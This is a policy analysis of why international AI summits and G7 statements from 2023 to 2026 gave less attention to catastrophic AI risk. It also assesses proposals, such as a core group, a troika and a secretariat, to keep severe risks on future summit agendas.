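The French government's interests had changed before the summit got its title. France had proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the French start-up Mistral AI raised €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

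It is less clear that France's partners wanted the same thing yet. In the communiqué from the June 2024 G7 summit in Apulia, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders, including Macron, still promised to "harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. That month, the French working groups started on themes that included little about severe risks. This is the best evidence of a host effect in the series, because France's priorities set the programme while the other governments were still writing about benefits and risks together. It isn't very strong evidence, though, because "manage the risks" is a stock phrase that did not oblige anyone to discuss a catastrophe.

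The new US administration's influence came later and reached further. According to Kraus, some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and in February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital rules that hurt American companies. A government that wanted to ease tensions with Washington had a reason to avoid discussing AI safety in any forum, whatever its name.

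### The G7, a forum that kept its name

The G7 is useful for comparison because its name and members have stayed the same. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US meet every year, with the EU, and all of them signed the Bletchley Declaration. But the presidency rotates, and each host helps choose the themes and the titles of individual documents. The comparison can therefore isolate the effect of a forum's name, but not the effect of its host.

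The G7 finished its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. It asks companies to test whether their systems lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. Companies should also test for offensive cyber abilities and for models that copy themselves or train other models. This list is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration and resembles what ministers wrote at Seoul seven months later. It also includes bias, privacy and disinformation, so the governments did not have to choose between remote dangers and present ones.

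The tone had changed by June 2025, when the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada, four months after the Paris summit, and issued the *G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025). The word "safety" does not appear in it, and "risks" appears once, where the leaders acknowledge that developing countries fear disruption and exclusion from the new technology. They wrote nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Kirton counts 47 commitments, of which only eight recognise any risk.

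The same source also covers 2018, when Canada was also the host and Trump was also president. Kirton classifies 21 of the leaders' 24 AI commitments that year as dealing with risks. That count must be generous, because the list includes several promises about training workers and helping small companies adopt AI. It therefore can't rule out the host country or the American president as an explanation for the later change. Kraus reads the 2018 document as mainly about benefits. None of its commitments mentions weapons or loss of control, so it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk.

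The decline in attention to severe risks between 2023 and 2025 is better evidence, and it makes a common cause likely. The G7 kept its name, but its members stopped describing severe risks at about the same time as the AI summits did. Kraus finds similar changes in other forums with fixed names. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies signed a pledge to reduce the dangers AI poses to elections. It expired that December, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference. In 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, NATO began planning to adopt new technology faster. Kraus chose these examples to illustrate a trend, so they are not a representative sample.

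The G7 and the AI summits also influence each other. Mostly the same governments prepare both, and officials who had spent months on the Paris text may have reused its language at Kananaskis. Canada's new prime minister may also have had his own reasons for wanting a statement about prosperity.

Pressure from Washington was probably only part of the common cause. The United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, so the other members could have written about AI risks without it. According to Kirton, only five of their 195 commitments were on AI, and most of those five were unambitious and focused on Africa. The African focus fits the explanation that hosts shape the agenda, since South Africa hosted the summit.

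### The language partly returned in 2026

The British government's summary of the G7 declaration (2025), from the technology ministers' meeting in Montreal that December, begins with "AI for growth". Its summary of the next G7 declaration (2026), from a meeting in Paris on 29 May, begins with "AI safety".

In the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), ministers made "secure AI" their first priority and recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and for "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They also planned talks on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They mentioned "design flaws" but not models that copy themselves or evade control, so only misuse had returned to the agenda.

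France hosted both this meeting and the Paris AI summit 15 months earlier, which produced no such sentence, and Macron and Trump were in office for both. Neither the host's nationality nor a change of government in Washington can therefore explain the change. The smaller group may have made agreement easier. Another likely reason is that governments had noticed AI becoming more dangerous.

*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes two shocks that made the G7 leaders rethink their interests before they met at Evian in mid-June. First, the release of Anthropic's Mythos model showed how vulnerable their computer systems were. Then the US government restricted access to the most advanced American models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of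 these models, citing national security, and that the company shut them down worldwide.

The leaders responded on 17 June in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Citing the rapid progress of frontier models, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks", and cyber experts to share information. They did not mention weapons. They also held a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, titled "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence" (G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch*, 2026). techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to American models, so their new interest in frontier AI came partly from a worry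 about being cut off from it.

The American position limited what France could achieve, but more on some subjects than others. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the environmental impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States, and that the ministers' text covered only energy consumption. The United States accepted the sentence on chemical and biological misuse, which its own testing centre had listed as a priority risk since June 2025.

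If the US government could accept a sentence on chemical and biological misuse in May 2026, it might well have accepted one in February, when it signed the New Delhi declaration, which had none. In that case, the omission was partly due to the host's programme and draft, or to other signatories whose objections are not public. This reasoning does not apply to loss of control, because the G7 had not described that risk again even after the shocks of 2026.

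The reporting scheme that grew out of the 2023 code lasted through all these changes. Companies use it to describe how they follow the code, and the OECD runs it. The leaders at Kananaskis promised to raise awareness of the scheme, although by then they presented it as a way to build trust among small businesses. In May 2026 the ministers praised a revised version. The presidency had changed hands three times since the code, but the OECD was still responsible for the scheme.

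### Present harms did not take over the space

The idea that later hosts corrected a narrow agenda explains some of the changes. More countries took part, and energy, jobs and access to computing power got more attention. But governments paid less attention to several present harms. Bias and privacy, which the Bletchley Declaration mentions, are missing from the Paris and New Delhi texts. Kirton counts eight G7 AI commitments that promoted gender equality in 2018 and one in 2025, though the 2025 list was twice as long. Growth and the adoption of AI got most of the attention. A correction should also have kept some attention on catastrophic risk, which the New Delhi declaration does not address.

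The idea also assumes that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

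Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

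In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

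This is good evidence against the claim about distraction as far as the public is concerned. It is less relevant to a summit, because a host with only two days has to leave something out, as Britain openly did. Hoes and Gilardi also mainly tested headlines about existential risk, although they included some about benefits. After Bletchley the opposite happened, and talk of benefits displaced talk of catastrophe.

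### Experiments on names

Researchers have tested the effect of a name most often with "global warming" and "climate change". In a 2009 survey of 2,267 Americans, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011, *“Global Warming” or “Climate Change”?*) randomly varied which term a question used. When asked about climate change, 74.0% thought it was happening, compared with 67.7% when asked about global warming. Republicans accounted for most of the difference, with 60.2% thinking climate change was happening and 44.0% thinking global warming was. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% for both terms.

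The result did not hold up well. Soutter and Mõttus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, repeated the experiment with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. This time 88.8% believed in climate change and 88.0% in global warming, a difference that could be due to chance. The name did not matter among conservatives either. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) notes a flaw in both studies. One group read that temperatures might be "changing" and the other that they might be "going up", so the groups answered slightly different questions.

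Names have had even less effect on what people are willing to do. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global boiling", among 6,132 people in two experiments, one of them across 63 countries. None of the terms made a difference. *Global warming vs. climate change frames* (Stefkovics and Zenovitz, 2023), a telephone survey of about 30,000 Europeans, did find slightly more belief in climate change when it was called that rather than "global warming", but no difference in worry.

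A forum's name could matter less to diplomats than to survey respondents. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that Democrats were not easily swayed by the change of wording partly because their views were already firm, and a government with a settled position on AI should resist the influence of a title for the same reason. But a name could also matter more to diplomats, because respondents answer in private, while a minister who uses unwelcome language in public can lose influence.

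The experiments also vary only the wording, and a survey of the public can't measure how a summit's title affects which ministry and delegates a government sends. The climate studies therefore give reason to doubt that the word "impact" changed ministers' beliefs about AI, but they provide little evidence on whether it affected who attended.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Interests seem to explain most of the general decline. The G7 showed the same decline although its name did not change, and part of the language returned after events in 2026 gave governments a reason to worry. The title alone explains little. Ministers wrote their most detailed text on severe risk at Seoul, after "Safety" was removed from the title. The British institute kept studying loss of control after it was renamed, and the members of the Montreal Protocol eventually controlled gases that its title does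 not cover.

The host probably explains some of the timing and extent of the change. France gave severe risks little space before most of its partners had visibly turned away from them, and India's text left out even the kind of misuse risk that the United States would accept three months later. The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody knows what a different host would have drafted.

The table below applies the five places to all the international forums compared so far. For the AI forums, the subject is catastrophic risk from AI, and for the others, it is the one named in the row. The table omits the British and American institutes because they are national bodies.

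| Forum and subject | Title | Mandate | Agenda | Agreed text | Follow-up task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Seoul, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Present | Ministers' text only | Partly present |
| Paris, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Partly present: misuse | Absent | Absent |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
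| International AI Safety Report | Present | Present | Present | Needs no government text | Present |
| Network of institutes, since December 2025 | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G7, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Partly present | Present | Present |
| G7, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly present: reporting from 2023 |
| G7, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Partly present | Ministers' text only: misuse | Partly present |
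| UN Global Dialogue | Absent | Absent by name | Partly present | Absent | Partly present |
| US–China dialogue | Unclear | Absent by name | Partly present | Absent | Unclear |
| Climate conferences: loss and damage, since 2022 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Climate conferences: fossil fuels | Partly present | Absent | Absent | 2021 to 2023 only | Absent |
| Montreal Protocol: HFCs, since 2016 | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present |
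| Biological weapons: verification, 2002–2022 | Present | Present but unused | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Biological weapons: verification, since the 2022 conference | Present | Present | Present | Undecided | Present |
| Nuclear Security Summits: nuclear terrorism | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Humanitarian conferences and ban treaty: effects of nuclear weapons | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present, for members only |

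In four rows (Seoul, the G7 in 2023 and 2026, and HFCs), governments described a danger that the forum's title did not cover. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention went two decades without negotiating on a subject within its title. A follow-up task coincides with an agreed text much more often than a matching title does, but that could be because governments that care about a danger create both. Counting rows would prove little in any case, because these forums are not a random sample and many of the same governments appear in most of them.

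### What a cleaner test would need

It is hard to tell whether hosts changed the agenda, mainly because countries volunteer to host AI summits, so a change of host partly reflects what governments want. A test would be much more convincing if hosts were chosen by lot or in a fixed order. Researchers would also need each government's written position from before the host announced a title, for example from a short questionnaire about which risks belong on the agenda. If they also had successive drafts showing which states proposed each change, they could tell whether a state had objected to a sentence on catastrophic risk or nobody had proposed one.

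An experiment could test whether a summit's title changes who attends, which the climate surveys cannot do. Researchers could send officials in many ministries the same mock invitation under different titles, such as "AI Safety Summit" and "AI Impact Summit", and ask whom they would send and who would write the delegates' instructions.

A rougher comparison will be possible in 2027 without an experiment. Switzerland will host the AI summit in Geneva in June, and the United States will preside over the G7. If the seven governments address chemical and biological misuse in a G7 text and then endorse a Geneva text that omits it, their own interests could hardly explain the difference, although an objection from one of the many other countries in Geneva could. If misuse appears in both texts or in neither, the explanation based on interests will look stronger.

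## Rules that could keep a risk on the agenda when the host changes

If hosts caused part of the change in the AI agenda, rules that limit their control over it might prevent some of that change from happening again. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo led by researchers at the University of Oxford, is the most detailed proposal for such rules. It was released on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees, researchers at several Chinese institutes, and Henry de Zoete, who advised Rishi Sunak on AI and helped lead the British negotiations for Seoul. They do not all agree with every recommendation.

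According to the memo, each summit's focus has mostly followed the host's national priorities. The memo argues that the series should keep its focus on "advanced AI", roughly what others call frontier AI, because no other forum concentrates on it. It compares options for five design choices.

| Design choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Host | fixed rotation; bids and a vote; turns by region; joint hosts | turns by region, with bids inside each region |
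| Secretariat | the host's own staff; a small lasting team plus the host's staff; an independent body | a small lasting team plus the host's staff |
| Participants | the host's choice; fixed members; fixed members plus guests; all countries | two tracks with different participants |
| Agenda | the host decides; parallel working groups; successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | successive hosts plan together, with a committee of core members |
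| Frequency | yearly, with online meetings and working groups; about every six months; yearly, with a meeting in between | yearly, with a meeting in between |

### Two tracks and a core group

In a two-track design, a fixed core group of countries would discuss the governance of advanced AI on Track 1 at every summit. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public. It would include many more countries, and the host would set its agenda. India could still have held its summit on access and development, but alongside a meeting on advanced AI that India did not control.

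Velasco and colleagues would choose core members by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its experts and its regulation. They name 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

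At Bletchley, all 16 core members had warned of catastrophic harm. None is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya belonged to the network of safety institutes. Switzerland is not a core member either, and only core members could bid to host, so these rules would have prevented the 2027 Geneva summit unless the group had admitted Switzerland first.

The two-track rule would keep AI on the agenda without guaranteeing discussion of any particular risk. Velasco and colleagues list "regulatory convergence" among the topics for Track 1, and the core group could spend a whole summit on that without discussing weapons or loss of control. The climate treaty has the same weakness, since its parties can meet without discussing fossil fuels.

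### What each rule would prevent

A troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together, would be the easiest rule to introduce because only three governments have to agree to it. Three successive presidencies of the EU's Council share an 18-month programme in much the same way. A new host could then no longer set the agenda from scratch. But planning together takes time, and the largest of the three may dominate. A troika also offers little protection if all three hosts want to drop the same subject.

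The memo therefore adds a multi-year roadmap, which a steering committee of Track 1 members would keep up to date. The committee would set the Track 1 agenda, so a host could not leave an agreed subject off it. The drawback is that the host would have less freedom to respond to new events. Who sits on the committee matters a good deal. The Paris summit also had a steering committee, but the French envoy led it. A member of that committee wrote in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* that France "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the earlier summits.

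A standing agenda item would be stronger than a roadmap, because every meeting would have to take up the subject unless the members agreed to remove it. If the core group decides by consensus, one member could block a subject from staying on the roadmap when the committee revises it, whereas removing a standing item would require every member's agreement. But all the members would have to accept the item at the start, and they might later waste time on it when it no longer mattered. They could also keep postponing it, as sometimes happens at the climate conferences.

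Even with these rules, a host could give severe risks a session on Track 1 and publish nothing about them, because Velasco and colleagues leave hosts "final authority over their summit's deliverables". Leaving hosts this authority makes the proposal easier for them to accept, but it also gives back much of the power that the committee had taken from them.

The secretariat would keep records and track promises, which would make it harder for a host to let a promise lapse unnoticed. Someone has to pay and house the staff, and whoever houses them may gain influence. China, for example, might not trust a secretariat at the OECD, to which it does not belong. Velasco and colleagues suggest starting with a small team and enlarging it only if governments find it useful.

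At meetings between summits, ministers and technical experts from the core group would check progress and prepare decisions. The nuclear summits had a similar network of negotiators. A host that had neglected a task would have to explain why months before the summit, while there was still time to act on it. The extra travel and preparation would be hardest on governments with few AI specialists.

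The rules for choosing a host would work more indirectly. If candidates had to present their plans two years ahead, core members could reject a candidate that intended to drop severe risks. But they might have little choice if the region whose turn it was put forward only one candidate. Velasco and colleagues also acknowledge that bidding favours rich countries and can cause political disputes.

All of these rules except the troika need the consent of the core group, which does not exist yet. Governments would probably have to create it at a summit. The host of that summit would draft a text that reduces hosts' powers, including its own influence over what comes next. A host might do this willingly at the end of its term, when the limits would mostly apply to its successors.

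### Objections and replies

Countries pay for summits partly because they can use them to promote their own priorities. Switzerland, for example, might have been less willing to pay for a summit with someone else's agenda. Velasco and colleagues accept that flexibility helped attract presidents and prime ministers to the early summits. They would therefore leave Track 2 to the host.

Other forums have found hosts without letting them choose the subject, which weakens the objection that a fixed agenda would deter hosts. Australia and Türkiye both competed to host a climate conference whose treaty neither could change. South Korea and the Netherlands hosted nuclear security summits under a title the United States had chosen. But those forums offered hosts a treaty or the American president's attention, and an AI summit with a fixed agenda might offer less.

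The complaint that a core group excludes most of the world is harder to answer. An engineered pandemic would spread beyond the 16 members. Velasco and colleagues reply that a smaller group can reach decisions more easily, that poorer countries already have a voice in wider institutions, and that Track 2 would be open to many more of them. They also propose regular contact with the UN. None of this gives non-members a vote on Track 1. By one account, states left out of the nuclear summits later refused to build on the results, and the same could happen here.

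The two tracks might also receive unequal attention. If leaders come for investment announcements on Track 2 and send junior officials to Track 1, the host will have kept the subject on the agenda but made it unimportant. Velasco and colleagues discuss a different worry, that the split artificially separates advanced AI from the rest of AI governance, but they think the unusual challenges of advanced AI justify its own track.

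The memo has no real solution for a government that has lost interest, and it more or less acknowledges this by stating that keeping governments committed will be "more important than any specific institutional design". None of its rules could have made the United States support a safety text in February 2025. The rules would have more effect on governments that are still interested in catastrophic risk, but only weakly.

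### The Seoul threshold plan, with and without the rules

The ministers' plan to propose severe-risk thresholds by the French summit had no one in charge of it, no scheduled meeting to review a draft and no automatic place on the next summit's agenda, so it could fail without anyone deciding against it.

If the ministers had instead made thresholds a standing agenda item and created the core group, a small secretariat and a troika, South Korea and Britain would have represented the previous summit in the troika, France the current one and India the next. This assumes that governments had chosen India as the next host earlier than they did.

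| Stage | What the rules would have changed | How the plan could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | thresholds become a standing item | France, which had already chosen another theme, refuses |
| Summer 2024 | the secretariat has to prepare a draft | it lacks experts, or members dispute its instructions |
| Autumn 2024 | core ministers review the draft | they cannot agree how to measure a model's help to a weapon-maker |
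| January 2025 | the committee puts the draft on the Paris agenda | France gives it a short session that no leader attends |
| Paris, February 2025 | governments have to accept, change or reject it | the United States or China objects, or France publishes no result |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | unfinished work returns automatically | members postpone it again or agree to remove it |

The core group would have excluded 13 of the 27 countries that had backed the plan and included China, which had not backed it. China might have accepted thresholds it had helped to write, but under a consensus rule it could also have blocked them.

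The plan would most likely have failed in Paris, because the new US administration did not want to discuss AI safety. The remaining governments could have published thresholds without the United States, just as groups of states made joint pledges at the nuclear summits. But those thresholds would have had little direct effect on American companies, which develop most of the leading models.

Still, the rules would probably have helped. Ministers would have seen a draft while the Biden administration was in office, and the public might have learned which governments objected to it. When the United States accepted a G7 sentence on chemical and biological misuse in May 2026, governments that wanted to go further could have revived that draft. In reality, they had only a two-year-old ambition.

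The ministers at Seoul might have achieved part of this much more easily by naming one government or institute to deliver a draft by a certain date, as governments at Bletchley did for the scientific report. Governments in Paris would then have had a draft to consider, though they could still have rejected it.

### Which rules exist in late 2026

The clearest progress is that hosts are now named earlier. Switzerland declared its interest on 25 June 2025, almost exactly two years before its summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The decision became final only in New Delhi, 16 months before the summit. The UAE will follow in 2028, and Japan has also expressed interest in hosting, according to *Collective Stewardship* (2026), a report by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, campaigners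 and academics concerned with human rights. These countries volunteered, and there is no sign that other governments compared rival plans or voted.

Hosts also cooperate more than they used to. Switzerland worked closely with India to prepare its bid (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The UAE's state news agency announced that the country would co-chair the Geneva summit (Aletihad, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). However, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues wrote in March that nobody had confirmed this (*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, 2026), and the August description by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications does not mention a co-chair.

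The host still controls the subject. Swiss officials chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality, according to a ThePrint report, *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*. The Swiss cabinet then set the theme and priorities. Schneider, the Swiss ambassador, said in New Delhi that his team would begin by looking for areas with "a shared vision and a willingness to make progress". This is a sensible way to reach agreement, but it puts a contested subject such as loss of control at a disadvantage from the start.

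Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) updated the memo in July in a paper also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by hosts and an improvised secretariat. They again proposed two tracks, along with a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. Public participation had grown a great deal, and they argued that it should not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

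Continuity rules preserve whatever is on the agenda when they begin, so their timing matters more now than it did before Paris. A troika formed today would consist of India, Switzerland and the UAE, and it would inherit an agenda without catastrophic risk. Governments that care about severe risks would have to get those risks back on the agenda before the rules begin.

### What the consultations for Geneva have asked for

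Swiss officials are considering how to make the summit series more permanent. According to the Global Network Initiative, they told a workshop on 6 May 2026 that they wanted continuity between summits without duplicating the UN's dialogue on AI governance. The more than 65 participants, in groups covering five regions, asked for a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines, reviews between summits and some form of independent monitoring. One suggestion was to mark progress on each commitment with traffic-light colours, as in a UN procedure for reviewing countries' human rights records.

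A register would have shown immediately that the Seoul threshold plan had no owner, which was its main flaw. But the participants' first priority was human rights. They accepted that summits should discuss frontier risks, but also wanted them to prioritise harms such as biometric surveillance and the water used by data centres.

An earlier consultation produced similar demands. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April with 55 written submissions. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no action, and wanted a few practical results with a credible way to follow them up. Many wanted countries to classify risks and evaluate safety in compatible ways, which is fairly close to the threshold plan. Others worried about autonomous weapons. The report's key takeaways for decision-makers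 do not mention catastrophic risk, and some roundtable participants wanted less "risk rhetoric".

Neither consultation was a representative survey, and people who answer such calls tend to care about procedure and participation. Their agreement on follow-up is still notable because they disagree with Velasco and colleagues about what the summits are for. Human rights campaigners and people worried about engineered pandemics want to know what happened to earlier promises for much the same reason. The two camps differ more over who should control the agenda. Velasco and colleagues would give the main track to a small group of governments, while workshop participants wanted civil society to have a formal role in setting priorities.

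Other 2026 proposals also focus on procedure. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* calls for clarity about how governments choose hosts and coordinate themes, and for a review of past commitments. Hickok and colleagues criticise the lack of a central secretariat and of any system for tracking promises from one host to the next. The two sources are not independent, since two of the four authors in Hickok's group run the Global Network Initiative.

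Outsiders can do some of this work without waiting for governments. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profit groups, promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track commitments from all the summits. It can publish a list of unfinished tasks, but it cannot put a task on the Geneva agenda. Switzerland can, and any country that backed the threshold plan could ask it to.
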